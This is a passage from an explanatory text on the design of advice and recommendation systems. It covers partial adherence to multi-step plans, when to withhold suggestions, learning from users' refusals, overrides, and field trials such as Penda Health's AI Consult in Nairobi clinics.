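The scores so far treat a suggestion as something a person follows or declines as a whole, but much advice comes in steps. A patient may start a treatment and abandon it, and a driver may take the first turn of a recommended route and miss the second. Following only part of a plan can be worse than following none of it, so the best advice depends on how likely people are to follow each step, even if that likelihood is the same for every step.

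In an invented example, a patient is offered a two-step treatment in which she stops her current medicine and starts a new one a week later. If she does both, she gains 10 points of health. If she stops the old medicine but never starts the new one, she loses 10 points. If she never stops the old one, nothing changes. Her doctor could instead suggest a simple treatment, such as a higher dose of the current medicine, which would gain her 3 points.

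Suppose patients follow each piece of advice with probability θ, whatever they did before. They complete both steps with probability θ² and give up halfway with probability θ(1 − θ), so the two-step treatment is worth, on average,

10θ² − 10θ(1 − θ) = 10θ(2θ − 1)

The simple treatment is worth 3θ. The two-step treatment is better only if 10(2θ − 1) is more than 3, so θ must be above 0.65.

| Chance of following each step | Two-step treatment | Simple treatment |
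|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 65% | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 3 |

If patients decided once, at the start, whether to follow all of the advice or none of it, the two-step treatment would be worth 10θ and would be the best choice at every level of adherence. So the doctor needs to know at which step patients give up, as well as how often. If 40% of patients take the first step and 90% of those take the second, the two-step treatment is worth 10 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.2 points. If 90% take the first and 40% of those take the second, it is worth −1.8 points. Adherence averages 65% across the two steps in both cases. A campaign that persuaded more patients to start would make the second case worse, while a reminder about the new medicine would help in both.

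### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a *Markov decision process*. Its *states* are the situations a person can be in, such as "on the old medicine" or "between medicines". In each state, the person chooses among *actions*. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state, and *rewards* are numbers that score the results. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person reached that state. A *policy* specifies what to do in each state. Its *return* is the total reward it brings on average, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less.

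When the number of steps is fixed, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. A patient between medicines gets 10 points if she starts the new one and −10 if she doesn't, so she should start it. Stopping the old medicine is then worth 10 points, compared with 3 for the alternative. By the ordinary calculation, the two-step treatment is therefore best, on the assumption that the patient will carry out the second step.

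### Advice that allows for refusals

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's full model, the adherence level θ applies afresh in each state, and a person who declines the advice there falls back on her habits (the baseline policy):

implemented policy = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit

The system should give the advice that makes this mixture perform best. Finding that advice is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The designer replaces each action with "recommend this action", whose rewards and transition probabilities are the same mixture of advice and habit, then solves the result with standard methods.

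In the medicine example, suppose θ is 0.6 and patients who ignore advice leave things as they are. For a patient between medicines, recommending the new one is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 points. Recommending that a patient stop the old medicine is therefore worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, against 1.8 for the simple treatment. The doctor should recommend the simple treatment, but should still tell any patient who is already between medicines to start the new one.

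Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that as adherence falls, the best advice changes in jumps, such as the one here at 0.65. When adherence is close enough to full, the ordinary plan is still the best recommendation. If adherence is so low that the best advice is to carry on as usual, that remains the best advice at every lower level.

A designer who knows only a range for θ can protect herself against the worst case by planning for the bottom of the range. If θ lies between 0.55 and 0.8, she would choose the simple treatment, which yields 1.65 points at the bottom of the range, compared with 0.55 for the two-step treatment. If θ is really 0.8, this choice gives up 2.4 points per patient.

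### What it costs to ignore refusals

The harm from ignoring partial adherence has no upper limit. In an example from the same paper, adapted here to medicine, a doctor's usual treatment leads to a state of health worth 1 point in every later period. A new treatment leads to the same state and adds a one-time bonus of 0.1 points, but only with the right follow-up. The doctor has never needed that follow-up, and after the new treatment, her habits would lead to a permanent state worth 0 points.

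A system designed on the assumption that she will follow all its advice will recommend the new treatment to gain the bonus. If she follows each recommendation half the time, a quarter of her patients get both the new treatment and the wrong follow-up. The average gain is about 0.05 points per patient, while the average loss is a quarter of the future value, or 25 points if that value is 100. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use this example to prove that at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, a plan that is ideal under full adherence can do worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large amount.

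Refusals can also help. If the doctor's habitual follow-up is better than the one the system recommends, a mixture of advice and habit could beat either alone. This can happen only when neither the advice nor the habit is the best possible policy.

Losses were smaller in the paper's two numerical studies. In the first, an operator decides in each period whether to repair an ageing machine or wait. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient in one of five conditions. Higher doses reduce the risk of death but are more invasive. Under full adherence, the best plan is a low dose in the two mildest conditions and a high dose in the other three. The table compares the ordinary plan with the best advice for each level of adherence.

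| Problem | Habit | Ordinary plan is still best at adherence of | Largest loss from using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Always wait | 88% or more | 13.34% |
| Patient | Always a low dose | 82% or more | 6.52% |
| Patient | Always a medium dose | 51% or more | 0.97% |
| Patient | Always a high dose | 20% or more | Close to 0% |

How doctors dose when they ignore the advice matters at least as much as how often they follow it. Doctors who give everybody a high dose instead do little damage to the plan, because it mostly relies on high doses when a patient is in danger. The percentages come from small textbook problems with made-up numbers, so they don't show how much a hospital would lose. But a designer can run the same check on her own plan before releasing it, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend.

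### Learning how people respond

The adherence-aware calculation needs a value for θ, which a new system does not have. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies how to learn adherence when it varies with both the state and the advice. In the paper's easier setting, the designer knows what each action leads to and what people do unaided, but not how often they follow advice. The algorithm starts by assuming that people follow all advice, gives the advice that would be best if they did, and lowers its estimates of adherence as people decline.

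This works because higher adherence never reduces what the best advice can achieve. If the algorithm overestimates adherence, its advice looks better than it is, so it keeps giving that advice until refusals lower the estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with poor advice stays within a limit that grows with the square of the number of steps in a plan. For a comparable general-purpose method, the limit grows with the cube, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the limit by eight instead of four.

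Starting with an optimistic value of θ is awkward in medicine. If the true θ is 0.4, the algorithm begins with the two-step treatment, and each early patient loses 0.8 points on average. Planning for the lowest plausible θ avoids that loss, but if every patient gets the simple treatment, the doctor never learns how many would have taken the second step. A small trial with close supervision of the second step would be a sensible compromise.

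McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, separate how people respond to advice from what their actions lead to. They assume that advice affects the outcome only through the action the person takes, just as estimating the effect on adopters requires assuming that an offer works only through adoption. The designer can then estimate people's habits from occasions without advice and their compliance from occasions with it, and simulate a new advice policy before anyone receives it. The assumption fails if the advice affects the outcome directly, for instance if a driver takes her eyes off the road to read it.

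The paper's recommendation rule weights the value of each action by the chance that the person accepts it, so a second-best action that people will take can rank above the best one. As published, however, the formula values later steps as though the person would act perfectly in all of them. In the medicine example, it compares 10θ with 3θ and recommends the two-step treatment even when θ is 0.4 and the treatment does harm. A designer should use the formula only where later steps do not depend much on compliance, or replace the later values with ones that allow for refusals.

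McLaughlin and Sinchaisri also reanalyse an experiment in which 490 people drove an electric car in a computer game, choosing where to stop and how much to charge. Without advice, their journeys took 223 minutes longer than the shortest possible time of 1,124 minutes. The researchers call the expected loss from a person's habits at a given point that point's *potential*. It was 58 minutes at the start and 41 at a later exit with the battery low, but only 7 near the destination. They propose giving detailed advice where the potential is high and none near the end. Nobody has yet tested this on players.

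### Reasons to say nothing

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, making no recommendation has the same effect as recommending what the person would do anyway. Chen and colleagues instead treat it as a separate action, which they call "defer", and there are two reasons to use it in their model.

Recommending an action can make a person less likely to take it, because in the model a person who rejects a recommended action picks a different one. A driver who would brake 70% of the time without advice, but who follows only 50% of instructions to brake, is less likely to brake when told to. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri rule this out by assuming that a recommendation can only make the recommended action more likely. On their assumption, giving no advice is useful mainly for its effect on later behaviour, for example if people stop listening to a system that gives advice too often.

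Advice also takes up attention, so Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty, β, from the reward each time the system gives advice. They prove that if the best policy still gives advice under a penalty of β, that advice, followed by the best later advice, is worth at least β more than giving none from then on. A designer can therefore raise the penalty gradually to find the moments when advice matters most.

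If each recommendation carried a penalty of half a point, the fitness app would give the cyclist no advice, because the best plan adds only 0.35 points. It would still advise an inactive user, for whom plan B adds 2.1. In the medicine example, suppose θ is 0.8 and the penalty for each piece of advice is 3 points. Proposing either treatment now loses 0.6 points on average, so the doctor should say nothing to a patient on the old medicine. But if another doctor has already stopped that medicine, advising the patient to start the new one is worth 3 points after the penalty, while saying nothing is worth −10.

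Since people differ in how much advice they will tolerate, Chen and colleagues built a second algorithm, which explores first and then produces a near-best policy for every value of β at once. It needs no prior knowledge of the environment or of people's habits. However, it requires a lot of exploration, since the number of trial runs in their guarantee grows with the fifth power of the number of steps.

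*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports an experiment suggesting that selective advice can work better than constant advice. Each of 1,096 people recruited online predicted how likely 50 defendants were to break the conditions of their release before trial. In the groups that could receive advice, people first made their own prediction. Depending on the group, they then saw an algorithm's prediction every time, at random moments, or only when a second model estimated that the algorithm's prediction was probably more accurate than theirs. The score was one minus the average gap between the final prediction and what the defendant did.

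| When people saw the advice | Score | Share of shown advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | – |
| Every time | 0.578 | 30.5% |
| At random moments | 0.578 | 68.3% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.622 | 73.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.653 | 72.3% |

The second model showed the advice for 37% of predictions, and people who used it did slightly better than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.60. In the random group, making advice scarce more than doubled the acceptance rate but did not improve the score, so the selective version's improvement came from good timing. A designer who looked only at acceptance would have thought the random version almost as good as the selective one.

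Selective advice also changed the kind of mistake people made. They wrongly predicted violations for 23% of the defendants who kept the conditions, compared with 38% under constant advice, but missed 51% of the defendants who broke them, compared with 42%. A court concerned mainly about missed violations might prefer constant advice. The selective method also requires asking people for their own answer first, which is reasonable for a judge but would defeat the purpose of an assistant that completes a line of code.

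### Withholding code suggestions

A coding assistant has to judge from the context whether a suggestion is worth showing. Suppose reading one takes a programmer 3 seconds and accepting it saves her 12 seconds of typing. If she accepts with probability *p*, showing it saves 12*p* − 3 seconds on average, so the assistant should show nothing when *p* is below 25%.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *When to Show a Suggestion?*. They use programmers' past acceptances and rejections to predict which new suggestions are likely to be rejected, and hide them. They tested the method on records of Copilot use, which can show how many rejected suggestions it would have hidden but not how programmers would have worked without those suggestions.

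Jain's 2025 account explains that Cursor built the same threshold into the training of its completion model. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward from showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, which is positive only if *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to show nothing as well as what to suggest, and needs no separate filter. This model, mentioned earlier, made fewer suggestions without losing acceptances.

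Like the acceptance rate, such a threshold doesn't account for how much each suggestion helps. A closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time may save a fifth of a second, which is less time than it takes to notice the suggestion. A whole function that they accept 20% of the time may save two minutes. If the function takes 10 seconds to read, showing it saves 0.2 × 120 − 10 = 14 seconds on average, but a 25% threshold would hide the function and show the bracket. A threshold on the expected time saved would be better, although designers have to estimate that time, while they can observe acceptance directly.

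### A simulation of leisure trips

Giving no recommendation should be more valuable when following a bad one does more harm. Someone who crosses town to a disappointing restaurant loses an evening, far more than the few seconds a programmer loses on a poor suggestion. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates 250 travellers in a grid-shaped city. After work, each traveller picks a kind of outing, such as a museum or a café, and the system may recommend a place. The simulation scores each outing by enjoyment minus the cost of travel.

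The standard system ranks places by signals such as popularity and reviews. The researchers added two rules for withholding recommendations. The first allows a recommendation only if the probability that the outing is worth the trip exceeds a threshold. The second limits *regret*, the amount by which the place is expected to fall short of the best alternative. The researchers compared the results on the 60th simulated day, after 59 days of learning from feedback.

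| Policy | Average value of an outing | Outings not worth the trip | Occasions with no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% |
| Standard system | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33% |
| Probability of at least 30% | 0.214 | 25.6% | 56% |
| Probability of at least 60% | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62% |
| Limit on regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% | 41% |

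All three rules more than doubled the average value of an outing while recommending less often. The regret rule closed about half of the gap between the standard system and one given everyone's tastes. It also reduced the share of travellers who would have done better without the recommender from 39.7% to 31.3%, a fall of about a fifth. Uğurel and Yabe report these improvements as roughly two-thirds and 30%, but their tables do not support those figures.

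The rules helped by removing the right recommendations and often by replacing them, because a nearby café can pass the test when a famous one across town fails. Making fewer recommendations cannot explain all of the improvement, since withholding more of the standard system's recommendations at random would have moved the average down towards 0.052, the value of outings that people choose for themselves. The system with perfect knowledge made recommendations more often than any of the three rules did, presumably because it had more good places to recommend.

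The regret rule also compares each place with others on the system's list. It cannot account for a bar the traveller would have found herself, so it only partly captures the fallback.

The travellers are simulated, and the researchers chose how they value time and how readily they trust a recommendation. The ranking of the policies held in 34 of 35 checks with different settings, which shows that it does not depend on one arbitrary number, but every check used the same kind of simulated traveller. The simulation supports the reasoning for withholding advice, but it cannot show how large the benefit would be in a real city.

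### What silence costs

The most obvious drawback of withholding advice is missed help. When Uğurel and Yabe raised the probability threshold to 90%, the system never recommended anything, and travellers did worse than with the standard system. Tightening the limit on regret too far also lowered the average. Missed help is easy to overlook, because a programmer can't complain about a good suggestion she never saw. It is most serious partway through a plan. With θ at 0.8, a patient who is between medicines and gets no reminder loses 16 points (6 − (−10)), far more than if the treatment had never been mentioned.

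Withholding recommendations also limits what the travel system can learn, because it learns from the recommendations that people accept. It becomes less uncertain about a traveller as she gives more feedback. By the paper's formula, an outing with an estimated net value of 0.2 has a 58% chance of being worthwhile for someone who has given feedback once, and a 66% chance for someone who has given it four times. A 60% threshold would show the outing only to the second person. If no other recommendation passes the threshold for the first person, she gives no more feedback and the system stays just as uncertain about her.

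Constant advice also makes it impossible to observe what people do unaided. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri need occasions without advice to estimate people's habits, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that when the advice matches the habit, nobody can tell whether a person followed it. People may also fail to learn. In the electric-car game, players given precise instructions such as "charge 45%" made near-optimal choices 82% of the time, against 51% for those given broad guidance. After the advice stopped and the traffic changed, those who had received precise instructions made near-optimal choices 47% of the time, against 61% for those who had received broad guidance.

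A designer can limit the loss of information by showing a small random share of the suggestions she would normally hide. Suppose a coding assistant hides 100,000 suggestions a day in some programming language because it predicts that programmers would accept 20% of them. If the true figure is 40%, the designer will never learn this while all the suggestions stay hidden. Showing 2% of them at random yields 2,000 observations a day, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 2 percentage points. If the prediction was right, each suggestion shown wastes 0.6 seconds on average (3 − 0.2 × 12), or 20 minutes a day across all users.

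## Finding out why users decline and what to change

People decline suggestions for several reasons, which a log of refusals does not separate. Many logs also record a refusal when someone never noticed the suggestion. Each cause calls for a different response, and the wrong response can do harm. If many users decline plan A because they have bad knees, a more persuasive description will lead some of them to follow the plan and get hurt.

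| Possible cause | How to test for it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The user missed the suggestion or saw it too late | Record when it appeared, and watch people at work | Timing, speed or display |
| It takes too much effort | Remove one obstacle for a random half of users | The obstacle, or the size of the request |
| It leaves out something the user values | Offer options that are equal on the target but differ in other ways | The score |
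| The user knows something the system doesn't | Randomize whether people can override the system, and compare results | The data, or who decides |
| The user distrusts the system | Present the same suggestion in different ways at random | The presentation, or the evidence behind it |

Suppose plan A requires users to book a gym slot every morning. The designer could have the app book the slots for a random half of users and leave the exercises unchanged. If 18% of the users with automatic booking keep to the plan, compared with 10% of the rest, booking was deterring about eight in every hundred users. If the two rates are the same, something other than booking is deterring them.

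She could look for factors missing from the score by offering users pairs of plans with the same expected gain, one at home and one at a gym. If most users pick the home plan, the score should take travel into account. Existing data can also hint at missing factors, as in the French job trials, where neither the criteria score nor the hiring score could explain some of the applications.

The app could ask users why they declined. This is easy, but users may tick whichever reason is quickest to select or sounds most respectable, so their answers are more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding what to change.

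### Learning from people who know more

Some users decline a recommendation because they know something that would also help other users. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) proposes training recommenders on such refusals. Its main example is a navigation app that has data on current traffic but not on every hazard. Suppose local drivers avoid a road because rocks fall on it. An app that considers only traffic will recommend the road because it is empty. Visitors may follow the recommendation, but local drivers will refuse. The app has better traffic data than they do, so their refusal suggests that its estimate of the road itself is wrong. The app can use these refusals to correct the estimate before anyone has an accident, and without asking drivers for ratings.

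In the paper's model, each driver chooses between two routes. The advantage of the first route over the second is

*x*θ + *z*

where *z* is the part due to traffic, which only the app can observe. The driver knows *x*θ, the part that depends on the roads themselves. The number *x* describes the trip, and both sides know it. The number θ is the same for everyone, and the app has to learn it by watching what drivers do.

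An invented example shows why learning can stall. Suppose *x* is 1 for every trip, and the app has only narrowed θ to between −4 and 4 minutes. The traffic advantage *z* is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10 minutes. The app's best estimate of θ is 0, so it recommends the first route whenever *z* is positive. A driver who receives this recommendation can infer that traffic gives the first route an average advantage of 5 minutes. Even if she knows that θ is −3, she expects to save 2 minutes, so she follows the advice.

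In this example, no driver would refuse, whatever the value of θ. The adoption rate is 100%, but the app gets no information from it and keeps making the same mistake. When *z* is between 0 and 3, which happens on 15% of trips, the app sends drivers on a slower route that adds 1.5 minutes on average.

Komiyama and Noda solve this with a third message, which tells the driver that the two routes look about equally good. Suppose the app shows it when *z* is between −1 and 1. The driver infers that traffic makes little difference, relies on her own knowledge of the roads, and takes the second route. Her choice shows that θ is negative, so the app lowers its estimate to −2. Even if it then went back to recommending a route every time, it would be wrong only when *z* was between 2 and 3. Drivers would lose half a minute on average on those trips, which are 5% of the total, so the average loss per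 driver falls from 0.225 minutes to 0.025.

In the full model *x* varies, so drivers sometimes refuse. But as the app's estimate improves, informative refusals become exponentially rarer. Komiyama and Noda prove that if the app always recommends a route, total losses grow almost in proportion to the number of drivers. With the third message, total losses stay below a fixed limit, however many drivers use the app.

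The limit exists because each time the app shows the third message, the driver's choice has a reasonable chance of cutting the remaining range for θ by at least a sixth. If the range has width *w*, the app needs about 1/*w* drivers to get such a cut, and each loses about *w*² on average. The total loss between cuts is therefore proportional to *w*. Each cut shrinks *w* by at least a sixth, so these losses add up to a finite sum. In one of the paper's simulations, the third message reduced losses by 99%.

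The app could also learn quickly with only two messages, by choosing early recommendations for what they reveal instead of how much they help. Total losses would still grow slowly, with the logarithm of the number of drivers. But early users would get worse recommendations, and they might leave if they noticed.

When the navigation app shows the neutral message instead of a recommendation, it still observes which route the driver takes, so it gains information. In the simulation of leisure trips, however, the system learned less when it withheld a recommendation, because it relied on feedback about accepted recommendations.

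The proofs assume that drivers all know θ, understand how the app chooses its messages and draw the right conclusions. A real app would have to identify drivers who know the area, perhaps from their past trips. The method also works only for knowledge that users have in common. If one user declines plan A because of her knee, her refusal gives no information about other people's knees. Asking about injuries, or letting each user choose, would work better.

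### When overriding helps

Employees who override a recommendation sometimes improve on it and sometimes make things worse. The Alibaba packers who used smaller boxes knew that some goods would fold, and they found out within seconds whether the box would close. The merchants described earlier lowered profitability when they overrode their data-driven tool. People have much less chance to learn which overrides work when the results take months.

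An employer can't judge overrides by comparing overridden decisions with the rest, because people tend to override the difficult cases. Suppose a shop makes $80 on products whose recommended price the manager changed and $100 on the others. The manager's changes may have reduced what the first group earned, or kept it from earning even less. To find out, the shop could block overrides on a random half of its products and compare the two halves.

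Even then, the average can hide useful overrides. In another invented case, 20% of the products are new, and the system has little data on them. Letting managers override its prices raises profit by $10 on each new product but lowers it by $8 on each established one. The average effect is a loss of $4.40 per product (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 8). Banning all overrides would prevent this loss, but allowing them only for new products would instead produce an average gain of $2 across all products.

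Designers can also plan for overrides. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) notes that Sun and colleagues designed an algorithm that predicts how people will deviate from its recommendations and adjusts the recommendations in advance. For example, if packers usually exchange a tight box for the next size up, the system could recommend the larger box from the start. This would waste some cardboard but save the time packers spend exchanging boxes. If packers instead choose a smaller box because the goods fold, the designer should add that fact to the data.

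### Facts, advice and trust

People may decline a suggestion because they lack facts about the options, or because they don't know how to weigh the facts they have. *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) describes a randomized trial that helps separate these two problems. It concerned Medicare Part D, a subsidised American programme in which older people choose among private insurance plans for prescription drugs. Participants in California had 22 plans to choose from.

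In late 2016, the researchers randomly assigned 1,185 people to three groups. A control group got a reminder and links to public resources. A second group used a website that estimated what each plan would cost them, given their prescriptions, and showed the plan's official quality rating. A third group saw the same information plus a score out of 100 for each plan, with the top three marked as recommended. The score combined only the cost and the quality rating, so it added no new facts. Both websites listed the plans in order of this score, but only the third group could see the score itself.

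In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. The share was 1 percentage point higher with information alone, a difference that could easily be chance, and 8 points higher with both information and the score. People with access to the score also reduced their expected annual costs by $94 more than the control group did. With information alone, the additional saving was about half as large and not statistically significant.

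Bundorf and colleagues conclude that people were uncertain about the plans and about how much each feature should matter to them. The score may also have worked partly by drawing attention to the top three plans, which the website highlighted. The difference in plan-switching rates between the two websites was significant only at the 10% level.

Time savings do not seem to explain the result. In the control group, 75% of people spent more than an hour on their choice, and the score raised this share by 8 percentage points. People who saw the score were still more satisfied with the process.

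A designer who measured only adoption would have missed most of this. The share of people who ended up in one of the three top-scoring plans was 5 to 6 percentage points higher with either website than in the control group, but neither difference was significant. Many participants were already in such a plan before the trial.

The trial also shows how few people may seek advice at all. The researchers invited 29,451 patients of a medical group, and about 4% enrolled. About 80% of those who enrolled logged in, and those who did were the sort of people who would have shopped around anyway. Bundorf and colleagues estimate that the people whose choices the advice would have changed most were the least likely to sign up. Redesigning the website would not help people who never open it, but a letter with a specific suggestion or a call from an adviser might.

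A drawback of the score is that it applies the same trade-off between cost and quality to everyone, although people may reasonably disagree about it. If they come to accept this trade-off as their own, higher adoption is poor evidence that the advice suits them.

Giving users some control over a recommendation is another possible response to distrust. The fitness app could let people replace one of plan B's weekly sessions with an activity of their own. Suppose this raised adoption from 30% to 40%. The fixed version gives its followers 7 points on average, or 2.1 points per user offered the plan (0.3 × 7), so the flexible version would do more good if its followers gained more than 5.25 points on average (2.1 / 0.4). The designer could test this by offering the flexible version to a random half of users.

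### Following advice to avoid blame

McLaughlin and Spiess cite studies showing that some people avoid algorithms while others rely on them too much. They model someone who follows a recommendation against her better judgement because going against it feels risky. For example, a judge may fear a public outcry if she releases a defendant whom the algorithm recommended holding, or a doctor may fear an audit. Loss aversion could have a similar effect if people treat the recommended action as a reference point and feel a bad result more keenly when they have departed from it.

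A doctor deciding whether to order a test illustrates the effect. Suppose an unnecessary test does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does 9. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance of illness is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. Now suppose an algorithm recommends the test, and the doctor expects that if she skips it and misses an illness, the blame will feel like a further 10 units of harm. She will test whenever the chance is above 1 / (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%.

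Patients whose chance of illness is between 5% and 10% will therefore get tests that the doctor thinks are unnecessary. These chances already reflect what she learned from the recommendation, so she orders the extra tests only because she fears blame. Adoption goes up, but decisions get worse because the doctor relies less on what she knows about the patient.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under certain conditions, the system should make a recommendation less often if refusing it has a downside for the user. The system can also give a neutral answer when it is unsure. As in the navigation example, this tells the user that the case is close and lets her decide without going against a recommendation. A hospital could address the downside of refusing more directly by promising not to penalize doctors who record a sensible reason for an override. McLaughlin and Spiess model how fear of blame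 can distort decisions, but they do not estimate how common this is.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Several of these causes appeared together when Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced an AI assistant. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda got these officers to use the assistant's advice. The assistant used a model from OpenAI, which also funded the study, and staff from both organisations wrote the paper.

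Penda's first version gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, AI Consult, checks the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes an important part of it. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice she can choose to open. A red alert interrupts her and she has to acknowledge it, but she can still keep her decision.

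From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, the software ran the same checks but hid the results. Penda could therefore compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference.

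The rate could be high because clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or disagreed with them. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software often responded too slowly to influence decisions. They rebuilt it to respond in under three seconds on average and stopped it from asking for tests that the clinics could not perform. Some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so coaches asked them to write during the visit.

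In March, Penda also began trying to persuade clinicians to act on the alerts. Clinical leaders presented real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. An experienced user at each clinic advised colleagues, and every clinician with AI Consult received their own left-in-red rate and a ranking against their peers. Over the following weeks, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others. Towards the end, the rate rose again among the clinicians who ignored the most alerts.

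Independent physicians rated a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how much lower the rate of clinically meaningful errors was among clinicians who had it.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The improvement may be evidence for actively encouraging use, as Korom and colleagues believe. But Penda was also repairing the software during the first month, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the improvement came from coaching and how much from faster and more relevant alerts. The estimates are also imprecise. The reduction in treatment errors could plausibly have been as high as 11% in the first month and as low as 7% later. Penda could have measured the effect of coaching by giving everyone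 the repaired software and coaching a random half.

The clinicians may also have declined alerts because withholding an antibiotic could disappoint patients who expected medicine. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek further care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Faster software would not solve that problem, but the assistant could help clinicians explain to patients why they are withholding an antibiotic.

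### Better notes, uncertain benefit to patients

A second study, designed mainly to measure the benefit to patients, followed almost immediately. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

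Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 patients whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. A co-author told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failure is rare in primary care.

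Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and experts were more likely to find the diagnoses and treatment plans in those notes appropriate. But antibiotic prescribing and the treatment of high blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups. An evaluation based only on the notes may therefore overstate how much changed for patients.

The researchers also asked an expert panel to review 1,000 cases with a red alert. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The adoption rate is 19.5% if only full adoption counts, and 76.8% if partial adoption is included.

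The panel considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. She followed the advice fully in at most 195 of these, so the panel thought she was wrong not to follow it more fully in at least 521 (65%) of the 805 cases of partial or no adoption. Private knowledge probably explains only a minority of these refusals, although an expert reviewing a case afterwards may not know everything the clinician knew.

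Agweyu and colleagues found that good advice often went unused even after Penda's first campaign. But the trial can't show how much better patients would have fared if clinicians had followed it more closely. To find out, Penda would have to randomize something that raises adoption and then measure treatment failures, which would require an even larger trial.

### Accepting wrong advice

Methods that raise adoption may also make people accept more wrong advice. Suppose an assistant gives 100 pieces of advice, 90 right and 10 wrong. Following right advice gains 1 point, and following wrong advice loses 6. The table compares two invented ways to raise adoption.

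| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Adoption rate | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 45 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 46% | 39 |
| Pressure to follow all advice | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78% | 36 |
| Help with checking advice | 63 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 65% | 51 |

Pressure produces the highest adoption rate but the worst result. People follow 27 more pieces of correct advice, but they lose 30 points from five additional mistakes. Helping people check the advice raises adoption less but does far more good. Designers can see this difference only if they measure adoption separately for correct and wrong advice. In medicine, they could do this with past cases whose outcomes are known, since giving wrong advice about current patients would be unethical.

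The AlphaGalileo press release *AI Recommendations* describes research on this problem by Buçinca, Gajos and Malaya. Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found that people often accept an AI system's wrong suggestions even when they could have made the right decision alone. In the new study, the researchers trained a system to choose whether to show a full recommendation, show a partial explanation or withhold the answer, based on the person's skill, the AI model's confidence and how much the person enjoyed thinking hard.

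The researchers tested the system in two online experiments with 316 and 964 participants, who chose suitable exercise for fictional patients. In both experiments, people who received help adapted to them to raise accuracy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The participants had nothing to lose from a bad choice, so the results may not carry over to a busy clinic.

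Penda's alerts show why full adoption would be the wrong goal even for a fairly good system. When the last alert about treatment was red, physicians found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 68% of visits, and the corresponding figure for diagnosis was 46%. These figures include visits where the software hid the alerts, and two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed. Still, many decisions that triggered a red alert were apparently sound, and a clinician who changed course after every red alert would probably have made some decisions worse.

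Clinicians seem to have learned from using AI Consult. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. Clinicians with the tool were avoiding some problems before it flagged them, although some may just have learned which details to write down. As they improve, the remaining red alerts are likely to include a larger share of false alarms, so a clinician who declines more of them than before may be using the tool well.

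## When adoption becomes the target

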